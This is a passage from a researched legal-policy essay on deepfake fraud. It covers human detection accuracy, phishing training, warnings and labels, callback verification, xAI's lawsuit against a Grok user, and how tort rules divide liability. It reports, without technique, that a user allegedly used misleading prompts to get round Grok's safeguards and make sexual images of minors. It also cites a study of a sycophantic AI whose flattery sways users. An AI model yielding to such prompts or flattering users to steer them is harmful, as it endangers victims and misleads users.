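Evidence from 2024 suggested that people might detect deepfakes no better than chance. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 48.9 to 62.1 per cent, which includes 50, so detection was not significantly above chance. Average accuracy was 62 per cent for audio, 57 for video, 53 for images and 52 for text.

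These estimates are too imprecise to show that people are guessing. For audio, the interval ran from 38 to 83 per cent because it rested on only eight results. The averages also combine crude and excellent fakes, so they are a poor guide to how well people detect either. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces alone and found almost the same average, 56.1 per cent, but in this analysis it was above chance. Results again varied widely between studies.

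The strongest evidence that people can detect deepfakes comes from five preregistered experiments with 2,215 participants, reported in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fixed their methods in advance, which makes a lucky result less likely. Barrington and colleagues put accuracy in these experiments at 80 per cent or more. Deepfakes with synthetic speech were harder to spot than the same deepfakes voiced by an actor.

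The voice game supports the same conclusion. Players learned the right answer after every clip, which helped them a little, but they already scored 67 per cent in their first five rounds. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 automated detectors, and the people did better.

The table lists the studies that report separate figures for fake and real items. The d′ values for Ivory and colleagues are averages across participants, and the others are calculated from the overall rates.

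| Study | Fakes and age of tool | People | Fakes caught | Real items accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mai and colleagues | Speech, 2021 | 260 | 73% | 68% | 1.07 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones, by early 2025 | 300 | 61% | 67% | 0.73 |
| Müller and Choong | Speech, mixed ages | 1,768 | 71% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Voice clones, by 2025 | 172 | 51% | 56% | 0.20 |
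| Ivory and colleagues | Faces, Adobe Firefly, undated | 172 | 57% | 74% | 0.85 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Faces, 2020 | 2,203 | 31% | 67% | −0.06 |
| Pavão | Hand-picked portraits, 2025 | 165 | 52% | 56% | 0.19 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Face-swap videos, about 2020 | 1,901 | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Chen and Goh | Videos of public figures, undated | 195 | 72% | 79% | 1.39 |

None of these fakes is known to have come from a tool from 2026, so the figures may overstate how well people can detect what scammers can now produce.

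### Familiar people and forewarned listeners

The quality of the fake explains part of the variation in detection accuracy. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, also cite familiarity with the person shown as a factor, which would help explain the good results for politicians and celebrities. Viewers know how a president talks and what he would be unlikely to say. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, report that participants in the experiments by Groh and colleagues did worse with a transcript alone than when they could also hear or see the speaker.

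A mother knows her son's voice better than anyone knows a politician's, but the little evidence on whether such familiarity helps people detect fakes is mostly discouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard a clone of a voice they knew, that of a professor, and correctly recognised it as a clone only 37 per cent of the time. For photographs, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. However, a professor's voice is probably less familiar than a son's, and none of the experiments described here tested parents on clones of their own children.

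Participants' expectations also affect their judgments. Researchers in almost every study tell participants that some items are fake, and Sun and colleagues report that this affects how well people recognise synthetic speech. The other items in a test also influence judgments. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that real voices seemed less real to listeners who heard them alongside good clones than to listeners who heard them alongside more artificial speech. Some of the distrust that Müller and Choong measured could have the same cause, since their 2026 game contained better fakes than the 2021 version.

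### Confidence, age and skill

Poor detection would do less harm if people could tell when their judgments were unreliable, because they could then check. They seem unable to do this with voices. Ivory and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. Average confidence was 3.79 for voices and 3.74 for faces, although participants did much worse on voices. Their confidence modestly predicted whether they had judged a face correctly, but hardly predicted this for voices. In Chen and Goh's study, viewers were equally confident about real and fake videos, although they were less accurate on the fakes.

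Age matters for policy because people aged 60 and over account for a large share of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. Few of the experiments provide much evidence about this group. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested students with an average age of about 20, and Ivory and colleagues excluded anyone over 30. Guo and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 24 judged faces better than older groups did. Barrington and colleagues found that age had no significant effect on how well listeners aged 18 to 77 judged voices, but their average age was 35. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend between 18 and 49, whereas older players had done worse in the 2021 game. These results are not enough to conclude that a 75-year-old detects voice clones as well as a student does.

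Skill makes some difference. Players who rated themselves as computer experts did about four percentage points better in the voice game than everyone else. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, outperformed 381 ordinary participants on synthetic faces. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), from the Australian university UNSW, also reports an advantage for super-recognisers, but a modest one, and some ordinary participants beat them. Ivory and colleagues found no significant link between a person's skill with faces and their skill with voices, so being good at spotting fake photographs may not help much with fake voices on the telephone.

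### Why most alarms would be false

Half the items in a typical experiment are fake, but very few everyday telephone calls are, so a suspicion about a call is much less likely to be correct. Someone who catches 70 per cent of fake calls and wrongly flags 20 per cent of genuine ones has a d′ of about 1.37, well above the average player in the voice game. If one call in 1,000 is fake, then out of 100,000 calls this person will catch 70 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 19,980 of the 99,900 genuine calls. Only 70 of the 20,050 flagged calls, or about 0.35 per cent, will be fake.

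In general, if p is the share of calls that are fake, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Even catching every fake would raise the share of correct alarms to only 0.5 per cent, because there are so many genuine calls that false alarms would still far outnumber correct ones. If a person caught 70 per cent of fakes, they could flag no more than about one genuine call in 1,400 for half their alarms to be correct. Groh and colleagues found that changing the proportion of fakes had no significant effect on how well people told real from fake, but that proportion greatly affects how often an alarm is correct.

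Ignoring the problem can therefore be rational. Someone who trusted every call would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a vigilant person. If the vigilant person made a five-minute call to check each suspected fake, they would spend about 24 hours on the phone for every fake caught. By the previous section's standard, that is a burdensome precaution, and most of the burden falls on people whom nobody is trying to deceive.

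The result is very different for calls that demand money. If half of all urgent requests for $20,000 from a relative were fake, 78 per cent of the calls the same listener flagged as fake would really be fake. The request is a much better reason for suspicion than the sound of the voice. A court could reasonably ask whether the mother should have rung her son back before paying, but not whether she should have heard that the voice was synthetic, because attentive volunteers who knew that fakes were coming missed between a quarter and a half of them.

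### From the laboratory to the telephone

Some features of the experiments make people look better at detection than they are in daily life. Participants are calm and know what to listen for. Pavão's participants spent about seven seconds on each picture, and did better when they took longer, whereas people scrolling through social media look at each one for a fraction of a second. Erscoi and Kinnunen argue that laboratory work systematically overestimates detection for such reasons. People can also fall for a scam they suspect. Bhatti and colleagues cite research on telephone scams in which people often complied even after voicing suspicion.

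Other features of these studies make people look worse at detecting fakes. Participants have only a few seconds of a stranger's voice to go on. The mother could have asked a question that only her son could answer, remembered that he doesn't drive, or rung him back. Even the scam clips in the study by Bhatti and colleagues stopped after 10 to 15 seconds, before the caller had made the request that should have worried listeners most.

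The two kinds of error work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger in a real scam. A realistic experiment would have to frighten parents with the cloned voices of their own children, which an ethics committee would probably not approve.

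## What training, warnings and checking routines achieve

Poor detection by untrained people would matter less to the law if a short course or a clear warning could fix it. A court could then ask why a target had ignored the warning, or why an employer had not provided the course. Employers have for years tested whether training protects against phishing, in which a message imitates a trusted sender to get people to click on a link or reveal a password. Phishing emails differ from cloned voices but rely on the same trust and haste. The workplace trials also have an advantage over laboratory studies of deepfakes, because they record what people do when they do not know they are being tested.

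### Training employees to resist phishing

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Between January and October 2023, the centre sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four groups, people who clicked on the link saw a training page. The page contained either fixed advice or interactive questions, and was either general or tailored to the email. In the control group, they saw only an error message.

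Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than the control group. Their odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance but is small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy, and training made no clear difference to the holiday policy result. By the end, 56 per cent of all employees had clicked at least once.

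The average understates the training's effect on those who saw it, since employees who never clicked received none. But few who clicked paid much attention. Over half of training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. The centre's compulsory annual security course seems to have achieved no more. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

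Interactive training looked better among people who finished it. Their odds of clicking on a later email were 19 per cent lower than those of colleagues who received the same kind of training but did not complete it. Finishing was not randomly assigned, however, so conscientious people may simply be more likely both to complete courses and to avoid bad links. Ho and colleagues reply that selection alone should have produced a similar advantage among people who finished the fixed pages, and it did not. This reply is only partly convincing, because employees could finish a fixed page by pressing a button, whereas the interactive version required an answer to every question and so was a stricter test of conscientiousness. Employees completed 33 per cent of the general fixed sessions but only 16 per cent of the general interactive ones.

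Other workplace studies are no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees in which those who received training did worse than those who did not. In a smaller trial by the same researchers, training worked no better than emails that warned of consequences for failing again. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, by Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, tested a message sent to staff at a Norwegian hospital shortly before a simulated attack. The message was meant to make them notice conflicts between their beliefs about security and their habits. Of the 32 people who saw it, 44 per cent clicked, compared with 65 per cent of the 34 who did not. The difference is promising, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

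Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email, and so saw a training page, clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not clicked. Much of that gap may reflect lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the page still raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the estimate cannot show that the training itself did harm.

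### Practice with deepfakes

Practice on deepfakes has produced larger gains, but under easier conditions. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 40 videos, half of them fake, and told them the right answer after each one. When the participants judged the same videos again, their accuracy rose from 63 to 68 per cent. With a second set of videos, it rose from 60 to 68 per cent.

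Participants missed fewer fakes the second time and flagged about as many real videos as before. Their d′, a measure of how well they told fake videos from real ones, rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 for the first set and from 0.5 to 0.96 for the second, as calculated from the average rates. They had therefore not just become more suspicious, but they may have remembered some of the answers. Even so, they got about a third of the videos wrong, including nearly a fifth of those they had judged correctly the first time. The study did not test them on new videos, which a target of deception would face. People who repeatedly took Pavão's test of AI-generated portraits improved little.

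### Warnings about fakes

A general warning tells people that deepfakes exist, or that they may be about to see one. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested such a warning in Britain with a well-made deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. Without the warning, 33 per cent of people who saw the deepfake among four genuine clips noticed something odd, compared with 34 per cent of people who saw only genuine clips.

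Another group learned in advance that at least one of the five clips was fake. Nearly half of them marked more than one clip, and only 22 per cent marked the deepfake and nothing else. Of those who marked just one clip, roughly two in five chose correctly, twice the rate expected by chance. The experiment shows that many people who look for a fake will mistake genuine footage for one, but it cannot show how much the warning improved detection, because the people without a warning answered a different question.

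A specific warning identifies a particular video as fake, so viewers don't have to work that out themselves. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that tested whether people disregard a video after such a warning. In the first two, a fictional local official appeared to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Some participants first read that the video had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating a burger.

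Participants rated guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say. The table gives the average ratings.

| What participants saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confession drowned out | −0.40 | −0.29 | – |
| Genuine video, no warning | – | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Deepfake, warned and believed it was fake | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

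In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without any warning gave an average rating of 2.14, so the specific warning removed about three-fifths of the video's effect. But in the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on the confession to conclude that the official was guilty.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the task's framing may explain part of this. Participants were judging an invented man based on an invented fake, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story. Nothing in the participants' written reasons suggested such confusion, but the researchers could not rule it out.

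Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, found the same pattern in two larger experiments with 1,250 people each, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). In another fictional case, a deepfake showed a woman accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning reduced the video's effect on judgments of his guilt but did not remove it. The warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", so some remaining suspicion was reasonable.

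A fuller explanation may work better than one line of text. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports that home-made political deepfakes planted false memories of scandals. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories after the researchers explained the deception.

These experiments are more relevant to damaged reputations than to fraud. A participant can think badly of a stranger without losing anything, but a mother who knew that her son's voice was fake would have no reason to send $20,000. The hard part of preventing a scam is getting a specific warning to the target in time.

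### Labels on AI-generated content

A label on an image shows that AI made it, not whether the claim beside it is true, and people tend to confuse the two. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people and found that labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. The labels also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images.

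*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels lowered belief in posts even when the claims were true, and labelling only some of the AI images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. The second effect helps deceivers who can avoid or remove the label, so the value of a legal duty to label depends partly on how many fakes remain unlabelled.

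Disclosure also has limits when an AI system misleads its own user. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a system that tended to flatter and agree with people. Among 2,610 participants, a warning about this tendency slightly reduced trust in the system but barely changed how much its advice swayed them. Telling participants only that the system was an AI made no measurable difference. A business whose chatbot misleads customers should therefore not expect a disclaimer to undo the harm.

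### The cost of general distrust

In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist. It did not make participants more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt, including for the genuine video, where the average fell from 2.18 to 1.49. They recommend avoiding such warnings because the warnings may encourage distrust of all video.

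Someone caught on camera can exploit that distrust by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated one politician's leadership at 4.4 out of 7 and the other's at 4.1. Those who read the apology rated both at about 3.0.

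An apology admits the offence, however, so part of the gap may be a penalty for apologising. By the study's estimate, the belief that the video was fake accounts for only about a sixth of the gap. Grohmann and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Schiff and colleagues (2025). In those, politicians who falsely called the evidence against them disinformation won more support than those who stayed silent when the evidence was written, but the results for video were inconclusive. The liar's dividend is plausible for video, but its size is still uncertain.

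Distrust also harms honest publishers. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI-generated image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Believing this reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter and perceptions of its quality by about ten percentage points, even when the photograph was authentic. A legal duty to be suspicious could do similar harm in private life, for example if a mother doesn't believe her son when he really has had a crash.

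### Routines that do not require spotting a fake

Under a checking routine, employees decide whether to verify a message by what it asks for, however genuine it seems. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) recommends "out-of-band" verification, which means confirming a sensitive request through a separate channel. For example, an employee asked on a video call to transfer money would ring the person back on a number already on file. A criminal who had copied the person's face and voice would also have to intercept that call to defeat the check.

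*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) adds that the phone number must not come from the suspicious message, since an accomplice might answer it. It also proposes that two people separately check and approve any transaction above a set amount. Suppose, for illustration, that a fake call persuades an employee 30 per cent of the time. It would persuade two employees who judge it independently only 9 per cent of the time, but the risk would remain 30 per cent if the second approved because the first did.

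Software can take over some of the checking. *CallShield* (2026) describes a system in which the caller and the recipient share a secret key. Each call uses a new random challenge that only someone with the key can answer correctly, so even a perfect copy of the voice fails. A family password also relies on a shared secret, but a scammer who learns it can reuse it. For phishing, UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the trial's researchers favour two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and password managers that work only on the correct website.

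These works offer arguments, but no measured results, in favour of ringing back and second approvals. The phishing data offer some indirect support. Hydari and colleagues found that training pages could largely eliminate employees' tendency to click again when the pages urged them to report suspicious messages or drew attention to emotions and mental shortcuts. Pages that pointed out telltale signs in the email made that tendency slightly worse. Telling employees what to do may therefore be more useful than teaching them what to look for, but this is tentative because each campaign had its own email and its own page, which makes their effects hard to separate.

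It is less clear that people follow routines when left to themselves. The university's employees reported fewer than 6 per cent of the simulated emails. At UC San Diego Health, an average of 84 per cent of employees were up to date with the compulsory annual course, but employees completed only 24 per cent of the training sessions they were free to close. Compulsion seems to help, and a firm can go further by setting its payment system to block transfers until a second person approves them. Only her bank, if anyone, could impose such a rule on a parent at home.

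Ringing back also fails when the target has no independent way to reach the supposed sender. A man whose online girlfriend is really a chatbot has no earlier number for her, and an investor who rings a sham fund will reach the fraudsters. Investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, so ringing back would leave much of the problem unsolved. Looking the fund up in a financial regulator's register would be a better check.

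### What care to expect from individuals and firms

Since training achieves so little, a court should not treat someone as careless for never having taken a course in spotting fakes. It is more reasonable to expect people to call back on a known number before sending an unusually large sum, but only if they had heard of this precaution and had a realistic chance to take it. Scammers create panic to stop people from checking, so failing to check is a better reason to reduce compensation than to refuse it. Banks may ask their customers for different precautions under the rules on payment fraud.

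Courts and regulators can expect more of firms than of individuals, because firms can decide calmly in advance how to handle payments and make the rules binding on everyone. For a company with a finance department, reasonable care should include calling a number on file before making an unusual transfer or changing a supplier's bank details, and requiring two independent approvals for large payments. These steps take a few minutes each and, unlike staff alertness, can leave records that a court can inspect. A sole trader has no second approver, so the standard should be closer to that for an individual.

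Proof that staff attended training should count for little. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends annual training and monthly phishing simulations for medium and large healthcare organisations. A regulator that accepted those measures as sufficient would reward firms for a precaution that reduced clicks at UC San Diego Health by less than two percentage points. Firms also shouldn't be able to shift the blame to the employee who clicked, since more than half of the UC San Diego Health workforce did the same within eight months.

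## Suing the deceiver, and dividing the loss when the deceiver cannot pay

A person who sets out to deceive someone is more to blame than the target, however careless the target was. The simplest rule would make the deceiver alone pay for the loss, which works when someone can find the deceiver and the deceiver has money. Otherwise, a court has to decide who bears the deceiver's share. American states differ so much on this that a target could recover most of the loss in one state and nothing in another.

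### The case for holding only the deceiver responsible

Existing law covers people who deceive with AI. Someone who lies to get another person to act on the lie commits fraud, and owes damages if that person does so and loses money. Someone who publishes a fake video of a neighbour taking a bribe may be liable for defamation, which means harming a person's reputation with a false statement. Many places also have laws against impersonation or the unauthorised use of a person's likeness. These laws apply whatever tool the deceiver used, so the man who cloned the student's voice would be just as liable if he had hired an actor to imitate it.

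A deceiver sued for fraud generally cannot reduce the damages by arguing that the victim should have been more careful.

The moral argument for holding deceivers liable is that they chose the lie and were the only ones who knew it was one. If toolmakers had to pay for the harm, they would pass the cost on to honest customers. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) takes the general view that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do.

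This argument shows that the deceiver should be liable, but not that everyone else should be exempt. A bank with careless security is still to blame when it is robbed, even though the robber is more to blame. The argument for holding only the deceiver responsible is strongest when the toolmaker took sensible precautions and the deceiver got around them.

### Why these suits rarely compensate anyone

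A target who wants to sue must first name a defendant. The student's mother has only a telephone number, probably a false one. Anonymity also hinders criminal prosecution. Krook proposes holding users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, but prosecutors would still have to find the user.

Even if the mother identifies the man, he lives abroad. A court in her own country might rule in her favour without his taking part, but she would then have to get the judgment enforced where he lives or keeps his money. The legal fees could easily exceed the $20,000 she lost, and he may have spent or hidden the money.

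Each of these obstacles reduces the value of her claim. Suppose she has a one in five chance of identifying him, then an even chance of getting a judgment enforced, and an even chance that he has the money. Her claim for $20,000 would be worth $1,000 on average, before she pays a lawyer.

Suing a deceiver is more useful when the victim knows who is responsible and the deceiver has assets to lose. A former partner who posts a fake video, or a business that advertises with a doctor's cloned voice, may be easy to find and able to pay.

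### xAI's suit against a Grok user

The company that supplied the tool can also sue the deceiver, and it may have account records that the target lacks. On 14 July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a user of its chatbot Grok in a federal court in Texas. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, describes this as one of the first cases of an AI company suing a user for allegedly generating explicit material.

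The defendant, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, was already facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. Maruf reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that xAI alleges he opened several accounts and wrote misleading prompts to get round Grok's safeguards and turn ordinary photographs of adults and children into sexual images. xAI's main claim is that he broke its terms of service. Although this case is not about fraud, a company could make the same claim against a user who cloned a voice for a scam.

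xAI asked the court to declare that Harwood had broken the terms and to award damages of an unspecified amount. It also wants a permanent ban on his using the platform, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. Finally, xAI relies on an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Its terms require users to pay for any claim against the company that arises from their use of Grok. Techdirt saw no sign in July that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI. No ruling in the case appears to have become public by early December 2026.

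A company that brings such a suit must show that the user agreed to its terms, which may be difficult for xAI. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports a similar ruling in October about the sign-up page that one customer saw in 2025. Users brought both cases, but a user whom xAI sues could raise the same point.

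The suit is also unlikely to deter many others. xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such material. Those reports led to at least 244 arrests, about one for every 300 reports. Several reports may concern the same person, and some investigations may still be open. Even so, a user has much more reason to fear the police than a civil suit from xAI.

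xAI's own conduct weakens its attempt to place the responsibility on users. Its complaint calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". Yet, as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) points out, the company had released a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and video the previous August. Tech Brew contrasts the case with one that Microsoft brought in 2024 against a group it accused of stealing access keys and hacking its image generator. There is no evidence that Harwood hacked Grok. A toolmaker has a better case for blaming the deceiver alone when he broke in than when he used a feature it offered to everyone.

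Many people who appear in such images are suing xAI itself. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four people in California. One of them knows the identity of the man she accuses of making the images, and police have arrested him, but she is still suing the company. In September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

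### Who bears the missing share

Suppose a target loses $100,000 to a cloned voice and sues the deployer because nobody can find the deceiver. The jury assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the deceiver, 20 per cent to the target for not ringing back, and 10 per cent to the deployer for skipping an inexpensive check. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the American rules for converting such percentages into damages.

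Under *comparative negligence*, the court reduces the award by the target's share of the fault, which leaves at most $80,000. Under *contributory negligence*, which Maryland still applies, a target with any fault recovers nothing. Many states compromise by barring recovery only when the target's share of the fault reaches a threshold, such as 50 per cent.

States also differ over how much each defendant must pay. *Several liability* limits each defendant to its own share, so the target loses whatever the deceiver cannot pay. *Joint and several liability* lets the target collect the whole award from any defendant at fault. In a threshold version, a defendant pays the others' shares only if it bears at least 51 per cent of the fault.

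Some courts and legislatures instead divide the unpaid share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), a California appeal court approved such a division between a driver who was 20 per cent at fault for his own loss and a defendant who was 10 per cent at fault. The driver had to bear two-thirds of what an insolvent defendant could not pay. The same method would divide the deceiver's $70,000 in the example.

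| Rule | Deployer pays | Target bears |
|---|---:|---:|
| Joint and several liability | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Missing share divided in proportion to fault | $33,333 | $66,667 |
| Several liability | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only from 51% fault | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Several liability, target barred from 50% fault | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Any fault of the target bars recovery | $0 | $100,000 |

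All but the last row deduct the target's 20 per cent. The deceiver pays nothing in any of them.

Under joint and several liability, a small change in a deployer's share of fault can greatly change what it owes. A deployer that is 1 per cent at fault owes $80,000 if the target's share stays at 20 per cent, but a deployer with no fault owes nothing. The two sides would therefore fight hardest over whether the deployer was at fault at all.

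The result also depends on whether the jury may assign fault to someone who is not in court, such as the deceiver, and states differ on this. If it may not, it must divide all the fault between the target and the deployer. The target's share then rises from 20 to 67 per cent for the same conduct, and a 50 per cent bar would defeat the whole claim.

### Which rule suits deception

Joint and several liability makes the deployer pay eight times its share, which looks unfair. In principle the deployer can recover the extra $70,000 from the deceiver, but a deceiver who cannot pay the target cannot pay the deployer either. But somebody has to bear the risk that the deceiver will not pay, and the deployer is usually better able than the target to insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. A target who took reasonable care should have no share of the fault, so it is hard to see why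 they should bear the risk instead of a careless firm.

The choice of rule also affects whether the deployer takes care. In the earlier worked example, the deployer could spend $150,000 a year on a check that would prevent $300,000 of losses if the developer did nothing. Suppose it omits the check, courts hold it responsible only for those preventable losses, and juries always divide fault as above. Under several liability it would owe $30,000, so omitting the check would save it money. Under joint and several liability it would owe $240,000, so installing the check would be cheaper.

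Several liability has another odd result when one wrongdoer acted on purpose. A jury may well assign 95 per cent of the fault to a fraudster and the rest to a careless website. The worse the fraudster's conduct, the less the website pays, although fraudsters are the reason it needed safeguards. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, avoids this result. Under its rule, a party that is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share. The *Restatement* does not bind courts, and a target would first have to persuade them that the website had a duty to protect strangers from its customers.

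Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They note that Nevada and Oregon generally follow several liability but make exceptions for certain kinds of pollution. But their proposal covers only harm that two or more parties caused unintentionally. It would help a target harmed by a careless deployer and a careless user, but as worded it would not make the deployer pay a scammer's share.

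Joint and several liability could also bankrupt a small company over a minor lapse, and fear of that might lead the company to turn away honest customers. A fault threshold protects such companies, but 51 per cent is too high for deception cases, because a jury will rarely blame the toolmaker more than the fraudster. It would be better to lower the threshold, or to impose joint and several liability only on a company that omitted a clearly required safeguard.

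### How mock jurors divide the fault

All these rules depend on percentages that jurors have to choose. Nguyen and colleagues tested how 199 Americans chose them when an AI system was involved. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, in which the loss was always $100,000. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the person who used the AI, and the AI system itself.
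2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned the rules for turning fault into money and divided it once more, while a calculator showed who would owe what. Some saw only comparative negligence and several liability. For the others, one of those rules was replaced by a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability.

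In the first phase, 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then used two measures to track where that fault went in the second phase. One participant, whose answers show how the measures differ, first gave 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI.

If the deployer should answer for its AI, it ought to take over the AI's whole 15 per cent, which would leave the victim with 10 per cent, the deployer with 55 and the user with 35. By this standard, some of the AI's fault "leaked" to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. But shares have to add up to 100, so everyone's share rises if a participant removes the AI and keeps the others in proportion. That would give about 12, 47 and 41. The victim or user received more than this proportional amount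 in 27 per cent of the answers. One of these came from the participant in the example, who chose 25 per cent for the victim, 30 for the deployer and 45 for the user, more than doubling the victim's share and reducing the deployer's.

The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame away from companies, because the higher one counts simple rescaling as a shift. But the lower figure is based on only 26 answers, about 7 per cent of those analysed. Even a modest shift can matter where a few points of fault can bar a victim from recovering anything.

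The law could prevent the shift by treating the AI like an employee. An employer takes on an employee's full share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19 per cent to the employer's 45 per cent. The total, 64 per cent, exceeded the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability.

Learning the rules rarely changed the participants' verdicts. Among those who learned a rule with a cut-off, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it in the third phase, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to avoid the bar, and gave almost the same reasons as before. After adjustments, the rules made an outcome on the victim's side of the cut-off 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Real juries may adjust their verdicts more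 in response to such rules. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Best and Donohue, in which juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 per cent in states where doing so barred recovery, though other differences between the states may explain that result.

### The cloned-voice case in the experiment

One of the four cases involved a fake kidnapping. A fan of a TikTok influencer used a generative AI tool to make one recording of her cloned voice begging for help, and older software to make others. He shared them on a forum. A scammer downloaded them and played one to the influencer's husband, who sent $100,000 without calling her. The couple sued the fan and the company behind the AI tool.

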